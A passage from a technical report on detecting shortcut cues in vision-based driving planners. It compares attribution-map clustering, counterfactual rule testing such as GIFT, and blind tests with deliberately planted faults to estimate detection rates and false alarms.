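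In simulated images, researchers know the exact gaze angle, head position and other parameters, so Fahmy and colleagues could check whether each cluster had a plausible cause, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. Attaoui and colleagues later listed the values likely to cause errors and counted how many had a cluster.

| Network | HUDD clusters with a plausible cause | Listed causes that HUDD found | Listed causes that SAFE found |
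|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 87% | 71% | 92% |
| Eyes open or closed | 57% | 50% | 64% |
| Head position | 88% | 60% | 80% |

These figures contradict the original paper's abstract, which says that the method identifies all the distinct root causes of errors. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) repeats this claim. Most of HUDD's clusters make sense, but many likely causes have no cluster. The 50% for the second network probably understates how well HUDD did, because six of the seven causes it missed were gaze angles, which have little to do with whether the eyes are open.

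Retraining improved all six networks. The table compares both methods with the better of two baselines that draw new images at random:

| Network | Accuracy before | Random selection | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
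| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

Fahmy and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points, but most of that came from having more training images. HUDD outperformed random selection by between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and its advantage was smallest for traffic signs, the task closest to driving.

People seem to need only a few images to interpret a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to choose from a list what the images in a SAFE cluster had in common. The students' answers were correct 89% of the time with five images and 74% with 15, although with so few participants the drop could be due to chance.

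### A comparison of 99 clustering procedures

A follow-up by much the same team, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), compared 99 procedures on six networks. The procedures combine different image features, ways of compressing them and clustering algorithms, and some use heatmaps. Two of the networks are for driving on the road. The first predicts a steering angle from a dashboard camera, and the second locates other cars.

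To know the right grouping in advance, the researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until the network failed. For the two driving networks, they added noise, blurred the image, darkened it or shrank it inside a black frame. They then measured each cluster's purity, which is the largest share of its images with the same alteration. They also measured the share of alterations that made up the majority of at least one cluster.

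The best procedure took features from a standard pretrained network, compressed them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN, without using heatmaps. The best procedures averaged 94.3% purity and found 96.7% of the alterations. They still worked well when an alteration affected fewer than 10% of the failing images.

The city car's makers may still have reason to use attribution maps. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking change the whole image, so a method that compares images by appearance can easily distinguish them. A reflection that occupies a few pixels would hardly change the features such a method compares, just as the source tags were too small to affect the clustering of the horse photographs.

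### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

All three studies start from images that a network got wrong. They would leave out a horse picture with a source tag, because the classifier labeled it correctly. They would also leave out scenes where a planner stops correctly at a red light but relies on a stopped car instead of the signal. HUDD and SAFE would find this shortcut only after it had caused errors.

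Errors are also harder to define for a planner. Developers can measure the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took, but a planner can differ from the human and still drive safely.

HUDD's clustering steps don't require the images to be errors, so the makers could run them on all 12,000 braking maneuvers. This would involve about 72 million pairs of maps for each layer, compared with 14 million for the largest set of errors in the original study. Using all 540,000 frames would raise the number to 146 billion. A bigger problem is that engineers would no longer have a list of likely causes to look for. They can ask what made the images difficult when studying known errors, but for correct decisions they have to judge whether the planner used a proper cue.

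### Grouping by concept

A concept here is a pattern that an internal unit or feature responds to, such as a yellow road marking. Concept relevance propagation, which Motzkus and Bernhard applied to planners, first passes relevance from the output back to a chosen internal layer, giving each concept there a score. The analyst then sets all but one of the scores to zero and continues the propagation back to the pixels, which produces a heatmap for the remaining concept.

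The scores from the first stage can replace the pixel map in clustering. Suppose a planner has three concepts, and they have these shares of the relevance in three braking frames:

| Frame | Brake lights | Red signal | Lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead on the left of the image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Car ahead on the right of the image | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Empty lane with a red signal | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

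The first two frames are 0.03 apart, and the third is about 0.85 from the first. The pixel maps of the first two might not overlap at all. Concepts can also separate strategies that use the same pixels. The rear of a car may activate one concept for its brake lights and another for its size in the image, which depends on distance.

They may still fail to distinguish between a planner that keeps its distance from the stopped car and one that uses the car as a stand-in for a signal, since both could use the same concepts. If the planner has a traffic-light rating, starting from that instead of the overall score would help.

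Prototypical concept-based explanations summarize these scores by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the concept scores of many inputs with the same decision. The center of each distribution is a prototype, which an analyst can illustrate with the closest real frame. The method can also flag a new frame that is unlikely under all of the distributions. For the city car, this could reveal a rare strategy that ordinary clustering would have merged into a larger group. The analyst still has to choose the number of prototypes.

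Local concept embeddings suit object detectors, which find many objects in one image. For each outlined object, the method fits a weighted combination of a layer's channels to the outline. The weights form a vector, and clustering these vectors over many images can show, for example, that a detector represents distant pedestrians differently from near ones. The method needs outlines, so it cannot find a cue that nobody has marked. It also describes how the network represents an object without showing whether that object affected the decision.

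### Results from end-to-end planners

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no published study that clusters attributions over many frames from a full end-to-end driving model. The two closest studies group a planner's internal features by when they are active.

Gagvani and colleagues recorded which features were on in each validation scene and linked two features if their correlation was above 0.35. This produced their four clusters for turns and speeds, with 27 to 64 features in each. A second algorithm, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. The clusters are therefore fairly stable, but they describe only what the car was doing, so a cluster for slow driving would not distinguish braking for a red signal from braking for a reflection.

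Motzkus and Bernhard's clusters are closer to visual cues. Several of their features respond to a car ahead and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and color. In one scene, however, the most active features were quite different from those that contributed most to the selected path. Clusters based on activity may therefore differ from the planner's strategies.

The method already computes a relevance score for every feature and every path. To get closer to a catalog of strategies, researchers could collect the selected paths' scores over many drives, cluster the frames by these scores, and check how closely the clusters match the drives the frames came from.

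## Testing by intervention whether a pattern drives the decision

Suppose clustering gives the city car's makers a group of 60 braking maneuvers whose maps are bright on a billboard. The planner may be braking for the billboards, or it may be braking for busy junctions, where advertisers often put them. The billboard explanation remains a hypothesis until the makers test it by editing the billboards out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

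Such a test can show that a feature strongly correlated with a decision has little effect on it. Zablocki and colleagues studied a network that labels faces as old or young. Of 27 candidate features, a receding hairline was most strongly associated with the answer "old", but editing hairlines changed the decision in the expected direction in only 5% of the pictures. Similarly, *TAB* (2024) reports that altering the attention map in a vision transformer, a common type of image network, may not change the output at all.

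*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) argues that because global explanations summarize all the data, they are much more vulnerable than local ones to confounding, where something that accompanies a cause is mistaken for the cause.

### The four stages of GIFT

Zablocki and colleagues published GIFT in a journal in 2026. The scores below come from the 2024 preprint.

The first stage generates a counterfactual for each of many images, about 150 in the driving experiment. Each counterfactual usually changes several things at once.

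In the second stage, a vision-language model lists the differences between each image and its counterfactual. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, shows nine differences for one street scene, including new parked cars on both sides, slightly closer buildings, a slightly cloudier sky and a brighter dashboard in the car itself. Any of these could have flipped the decision. The vision-language model also occasionally lists changes that are not in the images.

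A language model then reads all the lists and proposes rules that would explain the recurring changes. It receives the direction of each flipped decision only as "class 0" and "class 1", and it has no access to the classifier. This keeps it from guessing rules based on what should matter to a driving model. For a classifier that judges whether a car can turn right, the language model proposed 13 possible reasons for "cannot", including dense traffic, red traffic lights, pedestrians, a wet road and a bright dashboard.

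The fourth stage tests the rules on a separate set of images. A question-answering model first checks which images contain each rule's feature, which Zablocki and colleagues call a concept. They drop rules whose concept correlates too weakly with the decision before editing any images, since asking a question about an image takes much less computation than editing it. For the remaining rules, an image-editing model removes the concept where it is present and adds it where it is absent, and they run the classifier on the edited images.

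### The three scores

The correlation filter uses a score that Zablocki and colleagues call directed information. If $c$ records whether the concept is present and $y$ is the classifier's decision,

$$DI = \frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}, \qquad I(c;y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

$H(c) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and $I(c;y)$ is how much of that uncertainty knowing the decision removes. The score is 0% if the concept and the decision are unrelated and 100% if the decision reveals exactly which images contain the concept. Rules that score below 15% are dropped.

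The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average difference between the decision with the concept and the decision without it. If $M(x)$ is 1 for "cannot turn right" and 0 for "can", and $x^{+c}$ and $x^{-c}$ are image $x$ with the concept added or removed,

$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{c \text{ absent}} \big[M(x^{+c}) - M(x)\big] + \sum_{c \text{ present}} \big[M(x) - M(x^{-c})\big]\right)$$

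The probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS) is the share of images where removing the concept ends a "cannot" decision or adding it produces one. It includes only changes in the direction that the rule predicts.

The following invented example applies all three to the rule "traffic in the left lane means cannot turn right":

| Image | Left-lane traffic | Decision | Edit | Decision after edit | Effect of the traffic |
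|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | Remove | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | Remove | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | Remove | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | Remove | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | Remove | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | No | 1 | Add | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | No | 0 | Add | 1 | +1 |
| 8 | No | 0 | Add | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | No | 0 | Add | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | No | 0 | Add | 0 | 0 |

Half the images contain the concept, so $H(c)$ is 1 bit. The decision matches the rule in eight out of ten images, which gives $I(c;y) = 0.28$ bits and a directed information of 28%, so the rule passes the filter.

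The effects in the last column add up to 3, so the CaCE is 30%. Images 1, 2, 7 and 8 changed as the rule predicts, so the PNS is 40%. The difference comes from image 6, where adding traffic produced the answer "can turn right". Perhaps the editing model painted the new cars over a pedestrian who had been blocking the turn. In general, the CaCE equals the PNS minus the share of images that changed the wrong way, so a large gap between the two scores is a reason to recheck the rule or the edits.

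### The driving experiment

Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on the deliberately flawed right-turn classifier from the OCTET study, which also reacts to vehicles on the left. The pictures come from BDD-OIA, a collection of about 20,000 front-camera scenes labeled with the actions open to the car. Three of the 13 candidate rules passed the correlation filter:

| Proposed reason for "cannot turn right" | CaCE | PNS |
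|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51% | 53% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45% | 47% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27% | 29% |

The second rule is the planted fault. GIFT found it without anyone suggesting it, but did not rank it first. Zablocki and colleagues consider the first and third rules reasonable, so a person still has to notice that the second is not. The fault may also account for part of the top score, because dense traffic usually includes vehicles on the left. Editing in traffic only on the right would help separate the effect of dense traffic from the effect of vehicles on the left.

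They also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones it needed:

| Procedure | Was the fault found? |
|---|---|
| A language model guesses likely biases from a description of the task | No |
| People see images and decisions, but no counterfactuals | No |
| GIFT with a separate caption for each image instead of a list of changes | No |
| People look at the counterfactuals themselves | By 65% of them |
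| Full GIFT | Yes |

In the first row, the language model offered 15 suggestions, including rush hour, weather and bicycle lanes, but not vehicles on the left. Testing only the shortcuts that experts can think of could miss the fault in the same way. The third row shows why the comparison within each pair matters, since two separate descriptions of busy streets differ in many ways unrelated to the edit. With the full method, the language model needed at least 20 pairs to identify the fault reliably.

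The 65% is the share of people in one group of Zemni and colleagues' user study who used the word "left" when describing the classifier. The group had 20 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. The comparison group saw no explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), a study with 240 participants, found that counterfactuals did about as well as a simple baseline explanation.

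Zablocki's slides show a 100% bias detection rate for GIFT next to the 65%. The two figures are not comparable because the 65% is a share of people, while the 100% means that GIFT's output for one classifier included the right rule. The preprint reports no user study of whether people who read that output would identify the rule as a fault.

### Synthetic scenes and the quality of the edits

Zablocki and colleagues also trained 12 classifiers on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Each learned a rule such as "contains a cyan object", and GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was "red metal object", for which the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object". When the researchers combined the two by hand, the CaCE rose to 61.6%, from 42.9% and 11.6% for the separate rules.

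The test behind the 11 successes was easier because the researchers left out rules about shape and size, which the model that described the changes could not describe. Some margins were also narrow. For one classifier that detects metal objects, the true rule scored 37.4% and "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two of the 200 test images.

The CLEVR scores also show how often the edits failed. These classifiers were right on at least 96% of validation images, so with perfect edits the true rules should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 24% and 72%. For one cyan-object classifier, the directed information was 96.8%, so the question-answering model had labeled the images almost exactly as the classifier did, but the CaCE was only 62.2%. More than a third of the edits must have left some of the cyan object behind, added an unconvincing one or otherwise produced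 an image that the classifier got wrong.

Street scenes are harder to edit than pictures of blocks, and Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that edits of complex scenes can look unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for ranking rules than for estimating how often the classifier relies on each one. Failed edits would make the 47% for left-lane traffic lower than the share of scenes in which the classifier relies on it, and edits that disturbed something else could make it higher.

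The city car's makers can measure part of this disturbance with sham edits. For every frame in which the editing model replaces a billboard with a plain wall, it should also repaint a patch of ordinary wall of the same size. If the planned braking changes in 6% of the billboard edits and 5% of the sham edits, the billboards probably have little effect on the braking. The makers should also have people check a sample of the edited frames, because failing to remove a billboard can produce the same results as a planner that ignores billboards.

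### What an edit should hold fixed

Changing one feature of a scene can change others. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of how features depend on one another, so an intervention that makes a person in a photograph older also makes gray hair and glasses more likely. In driving, rain brings wet asphalt, reflections, headlights and slower traffic.

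The right edit depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether the planner relies on raindrops on the lens, the makers should add the drops and leave the road dry. They need to add the puddles and headlights as well if they want to find out how it behaves in rain. The billboard claim is about reliance on one cue, so they should test it with the narrower kind of edit.

Removing a billboard while keeping the rest of the scene the same is harder for a planner than for a single-image classifier. A planner may use images from six cameras, or from two moments, as GTRS does. The billboard has to be removed from every view and every moment, along with its reflection in a wet road. If it is removed from only one of them, the planner receives a scene that could not exist, and its reaction is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary driving.

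### Rare cues and interchangeable cues

GIFT's correlation filter could discard exactly the kind of rule that matters in a safety case. Suppose that a billboard appears in 1% of the test frames and always makes the planner brake, and that the planner brakes in half of all the frames. The directed information is then

$$\frac{h(0.01) - \tfrac12 h(0.02)}{h(0.01)} = \frac{0.0808 - 0.0707}{0.0808} \approx 12.5\%$$

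where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. This is below the threshold of 15%, so GIFT would drop the rule without editing a single frame. In the driving experiment, the filter removed red traffic lights and pedestrians, and nobody tested whether adding them would have changed the decision. For a short list of dangerous cues, the makers should skip the filter and go straight to the edits.

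Testing one cue at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other. In the face classifier, glasses had a PNS of 16% and a receding hairline 5%, but editing both together gave 25.4%. If the planner brakes for either a red signal or a stopped car, removing only one of them from a frame that contains both changes nothing, and an assessor could wrongly conclude that the planner uses neither. The makers should therefore test the cues separately and together. Removing the car and leaving the signal red is the most useful edit for finding out whether the planner uses the stopped car as a stand-in for the signal. If the planner then drives on, the test confirms the shortcut for that frame.

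In one scene, Zemni and colleagues found that OCTET could change a classifier's decision to "stop" by turning on another vehicle's brake lights, as well as by changing the car directly in front. They called this unexpected. The result comes from a single image, so it is still only a candidate for a general rule, but it is worth testing by intervention.

Other tools can also suggest candidates. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, generate images that strongly activate a classifier and derive a written explanation from them, without using recorded data. This might expose a cue that never appeared in the test drives, but it can't show how often the cue occurs in the ODD. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent a function that returns the classifier's score for any list of images, so the agent can test its own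 hypotheses. Zablocki and colleagues tried something similar by feeding the causal scores back to a language model, but found the results unsatisfactory. They used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

### From a classifier to a planner

In the driving experiment, GIFT found the single fault planted in a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer about one image. Estimating what share of faults it would find would require planting many faults of different kinds. The fault also concerned cars, which OCTET can move, add and remove. If a generator can't draw a lens smear, none of its counterfactuals will contain one, and the later stages will have no evidence about smears to summarize.

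The limitation to yes-or-no outputs is easier to overcome. To apply OCTET to a network that marks the drivable area of a street, Zemni and colleagues changed only the part of the objective that describes the desired output. For the city car, the objective could ask for a similar scene in which the planned deceleration is at least 0.5 m/s² lower. In the fourth stage, the makers could count the frames in which an edit changes the deceleration by more than 0.5 m/s². They shouldn't rely on the average change alone, because it doesn't distinguish ten frames that each change by 0.1 m/s² from nine that don't change and one that changes by 1 m/s².

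### Reporting effects for each ODD cell

CaCE and PNS are averages over the test images, so a strong effect in a rare condition can almost disappear. Suppose the makers remove billboards from braking frames in several conditions and get these results:

| Condition | Share of braking decisions | Frames edited | Braking changed after the billboard's removal | Braking changed after a sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
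| Day, dry | 60% | 200 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Night, dry | 18% | 100 | 6 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| Night, rain | 2% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 1 (2%) |
| All others | 20% | 100 | 2 (2%) | 1 (1%) |

If billboards are equally common in all conditions, the average weighted by exposure is 2.9%, but the rate on rainy nights is 40%. A random sample of 200 frames would contain about four from rainy nights, so the makers would probably not have noticed.

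Each row should state how many drives and different billboards the frames came from. The 95% interval for 20 changes in 50 frames is about 26% to 55% only if the frames are independent.

They should also report changes toward braking and away from it separately. A bright panel might make the planner brake in 30% of night frames, where the panel resembles a red signal, and stop the planner from braking in 30% of day frames, where the panel hides a red signal. With equal numbers of day and night frames, the CaCE would be zero, although the panel changes 30% of the decisions.

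Dividing the results into many cells creates false alarms. If the true rate were 2% everywhere and the makers edited 50 frames in each of the 243 cells, about four cells would show 8% or more by chance. The makers should repeat the test on fresh frames from the worst cells before drawing conclusions about those cells.

The table covers only braking decisions with a billboard in view, so it still doesn't give the frequency required for the safety case. If a billboard is in view for 10% of braking decisions, removing it changes about 0.29% of all braking decisions, including changes that the edits themselves cause. Adding billboards to frames that have none is a faster way to search for vulnerable cells, because the makers don't have to wait until a test car passes one on a rainy night. But the claim is about cues that were present in the original frames, so only the removals count toward its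 frequency.

### Closed-loop simulation

Editing a frame shows how the planner's next path changes, but not what happens to the car afterwards. A closed-loop simulator moves the car along the planned path, renders what the cameras would then see and passes those images back to the planner. The makers can run the same drive with and without the billboard and compare speeds, stopping distances and collisions.

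The results can differ a lot from those for single frames. If a billboard causes braking at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car loses less than 1 km/h and nobody notices. If the planner keeps braking for two seconds, the car loses 14 km/h, which could surprise a driver behind it. A planner that ignores a red signal in one frame may correct itself in the next, or keep ignoring the signal and enter the junction.

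A simulator also makes cleaner changes than an image editor. When the makers delete a car from the simulated scene, its shadow and reflections disappear too, in every camera and at every moment. But after the planner first reacts, it receives different images in the two runs, and other road users may respond differently too. The makers should therefore record both the outcome of the whole drive and the moment when the paths first diverge, which shows the direct effect of the cue. They should also repeat each pair of runs with different traffic.

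Simulated images can lack a cue that the planner uses. For example, if the planner relies on the gloss of one supplier's road paint and the simulator draws all paint matte, the shortcut will not appear in any run. Finding no effect in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in edited camera frames. The makers can check the simulator by recreating some recorded scenes and seeing whether the planner reacts to the same edits in both versions.

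## Measuring how often the procedure misses a known fault

The 540,000 clean maps should reassure the city car's makers only if their procedure would have revealed braking that depended on a cue outside the road scene.

Suppose an assessor initially saw a 20% chance that the planner relied on such a cue often enough for it to come up in the test drives. If the procedure finds 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%. If it finds half of them, the chance falls only to 11%, and if it finds none, the chance stays at 20%.

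The makers can't measure the detection rate from ordinary drives, because nobody knows which faults the planner has. They have to create some faults themselves, as researchers did with the right-turn classifier, and count how many the procedure finds.

### Planting faults and running the procedure blind

The makers would train copies of the planner on altered recordings. For example, they could draw a parking sticker on the windshield in most of the recordings where the driver braked and in few of the others, so that a copy learns to brake when the sticker is in view. They would also train some copies on unaltered recordings. Someone outside the assessment team would then give all the copies random names and keep the key. The assessors would run the whole procedure on each copy, from the maps to the edited frames, and write down which copies rely on an improper cue and what it is.

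The planted cues should range from obvious to nearly invisible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses three kinds for image classifiers: a colored square in the corner, a type of background that goes with the class, and a color cast over the whole image. The cues should also vary in how strongly they correlate with the decision. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers at ten levels of correlation between a lung condition and the direction of the X-ray. Editing the direction changed more decisions when the planted correlation was stronger, while a control alteration had about the same effect at every level. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied how many training images contained a planted patch.

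The makers also have to check that each copy learned its shortcut, or they will count a miss where there was nothing to find. Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They treated a model as relying on the cue if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by looking at existing examples, without editing them, where the cue is present but the correct answer differs from the one the cue suggests. For the city car, those would be frames with a sticker and no reason to brake.

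### Adebayo and colleagues' experiments

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognize ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, then tested three types of explanation:

- Attribution maps, from four methods based on gradients.
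- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user illustrates with example images.
- Training point ranking, which estimates which training images most influenced a prediction.

They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover all four methods and all three tasks.

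| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the cue, cue in the image, against a map that marks only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Clean model, cue in the image, against a map that marks only the cue | 0.41–0.81 | Not given |
| Model that relies on the cue against clean model, no cue in the image | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they barely showed the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. The clean models' maps also highlighted the tag. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the clean models scored 0.76 and the models that relied on the tag scored 0.71, so a person looking for the tag could easily have concluded that the wrong model relied on it.

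The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the cue and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, since many are low, so the two models' maps differed. But the user can't conclude from a difference that one model is faulty, because two clean models might differ as much.

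Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It did poorly on blur even when they tested for it. A related method proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Training point ranking helped only if the user chose a test image that contained the cue.

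They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned half the conditions' participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and gave the others no warning. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
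|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The other explanations made people slightly more doubtful about it, but a rating of 3 would not prevent deployment.

These results make it unreasonable to assume, without measuring, that the makers' procedure has a high detection rate. They don't provide that rate, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test relevance propagation and studied explanations one image at a time, without clustering them or confirming suspicions by intervention.

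### The reply in Explainer Divergence Scores

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations contain more information about hidden shortcuts than those experiments suggest. It also criticizes the similarity measure, which in a toy example gave an ideal heatmap 1.000 for showing a known cue but gave a heatmap of pure noise 0.965.

They replaced the human user with a second network, which receives one explanation and has to decide whether it came from a faulty model or a clean one. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. The second network learned from 70 of each, and they tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the score, so 50% means that it found no usable information. They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes:

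| Shapes | Planted cue | Attribution maps | Training point ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| | Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| | Noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Three-dimensional | Small square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| | Stripe | 99.6% | 87% | 72% |
| | Noise over the whole image | 99% | 70% | 57% |

With the three-dimensional shapes, the maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

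This is evidence that the maps are informative, but it doesn't show that anyone can find an unknown shortcut, because the second network had learned from 70 models with the same cue it was trained to detect. The city car's makers could train a similar network on maps from their altered copies and run it on maps from the real planner. It might detect a color cast that reviewers would miss, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a shortcut unlike the planted ones.

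### Tests of whole procedures in 2026

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) tests a complete aggregation procedure on audio classifiers. The procedure finds the parts of each clip that mattered to the decision, then uses six audio-language models to describe them and another language model to condense the descriptions into recurring concepts. It keeps a concept only if at least three of the six models agree on it.

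Researchers trained classifiers on clips in which one sound accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. In four of five cases, performance dropped without the accompanying sound, so they counted four learned shortcuts. The procedure clearly named three of them. For birds accompanied by wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to identify it. Three out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the detection rate, which is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless.

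Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. However, the concepts for a clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion". They could explain "beep" as music cut off abruptly and "explosion" as misheard applause, but a reviewer who didn't know the classifier was clean would have had to investigate.

Liu and Yang (2026) ran a larger blind test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, examine 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra could query the models but not look inside them. Of the 32 models, 24 had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the 72 sessions count as only 24 independent tests, and the 95% interval for the detection rate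 is 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect.

The makers can't expect to do as well with camera images, because the stroke models had only 25 inputs and the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. But they can copy Liu and Yang's scoring method. Liu and Yang set the rules for what counts as finding a flaw before the first session and used a program to apply them.

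*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also looks for unknown cues, by identifying suspicious concepts in image models. Suppressing these concepts improved accuracy on the groups where the models did worst, which suggests that the method finds harmful cues but doesn't show how many it misses.

### The corrected bound

Suppose a share $p$ of frames depends on an improper cue, and the procedure reveals each such frame with probability $s$. A randomly chosen frame then produces a finding with probability $ps$, and the 95% upper bound after $n$ independent frames without a finding is

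$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

The makers earlier calculated bounds of 0.05% for a cue that affects scattered frames in a drive and 1% for one that lasts a whole drive. Both bounds came from 300 clean drives, so for both, $s$ is the chance that the procedure reveals a cue in a drive where it affected the braking.

To measure how often the procedure misses a known fault, suppose the assessors train 24 faulty copies of the driving model, six for each of four shortcuts. They examine every copy on two sets of 300 drives. The cue that triggers the copy's shortcut is present in 30 drives of one set and in one drive of the other.

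| Planted shortcut | Copies found, cue in 30 drives | Copies found, cue in one drive |
|---|---|---|
| Parking sticker on the windshield | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Faint smear on the windshield | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Parking sticker, but only on a wet road | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Slight color cast over the whole image | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

When the cue is in one drive, the assessors find 12 of 24 faults, so $s$ is 0.5 and both bounds double:

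| Detection rate | Bound for a cue in scattered frames | Bound for a cue that lasts a whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 100% |
| 0 | None | None |

The 0.5 is itself an estimate, based on 12 finds in 24 attempts. Its 95% interval is about 29% to 71%, and at 29% the bounds would be 0.17% and 3.4%.

The formula also assumes that misses happen by chance, so that the procedure has more opportunities to reveal a cue that appears in more drives. This seems true of the sticker, but it isn't true of the color cast, which the assessors found in one copy out of six whether it was in one drive or 30. If the procedure can never reveal the cast in the other five copies, a planner with such a fault has at least an 83% chance of a clean result however many drives the makers record. The makers therefore can't state any 95% bound for color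 casts. Repeating the analysis may not help either, since Liu and Yang's three sessions always agreed.

### False alarms and the reviewers' workload

A procedure can reach a high detection rate by flagging almost everything, so the clean copies matter as much as the faulty ones. Let $f$ be the share of proper decisions that the procedure flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

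Suppose 12 of the 12,000 braking maneuvers (0.1%) depend on an improper cue. With $s = 0.5$, the procedure flags six of them. If $f$ is 2%, it also flags about 240 proper maneuvers, so only 2.4% of the flags are correct. At 20 minutes per flag to edit the frame and rerun the planner, the reviewers need 82 hours to find the six cases.

Tired reviewers will dismiss some real cases too. If they dismiss half of the real cases, the detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the bound for a whole-drive cue rises from 2% to 4%. The blind test should therefore include the reviewers and give them as many flags as they would get in the real assessment.

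A reviewer may have to sort through many reports of small or nonexistent problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had chosen in advance. Most of these were real but small effects, though 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Sessions on clean models listed 17 problems on average, compared with ten on flawed models. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 sessions that found it, which would save a reviewer time. But 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models listed at least one problem, so a reviewer can't assume that the first item is serious.

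### Planted faults and real faults

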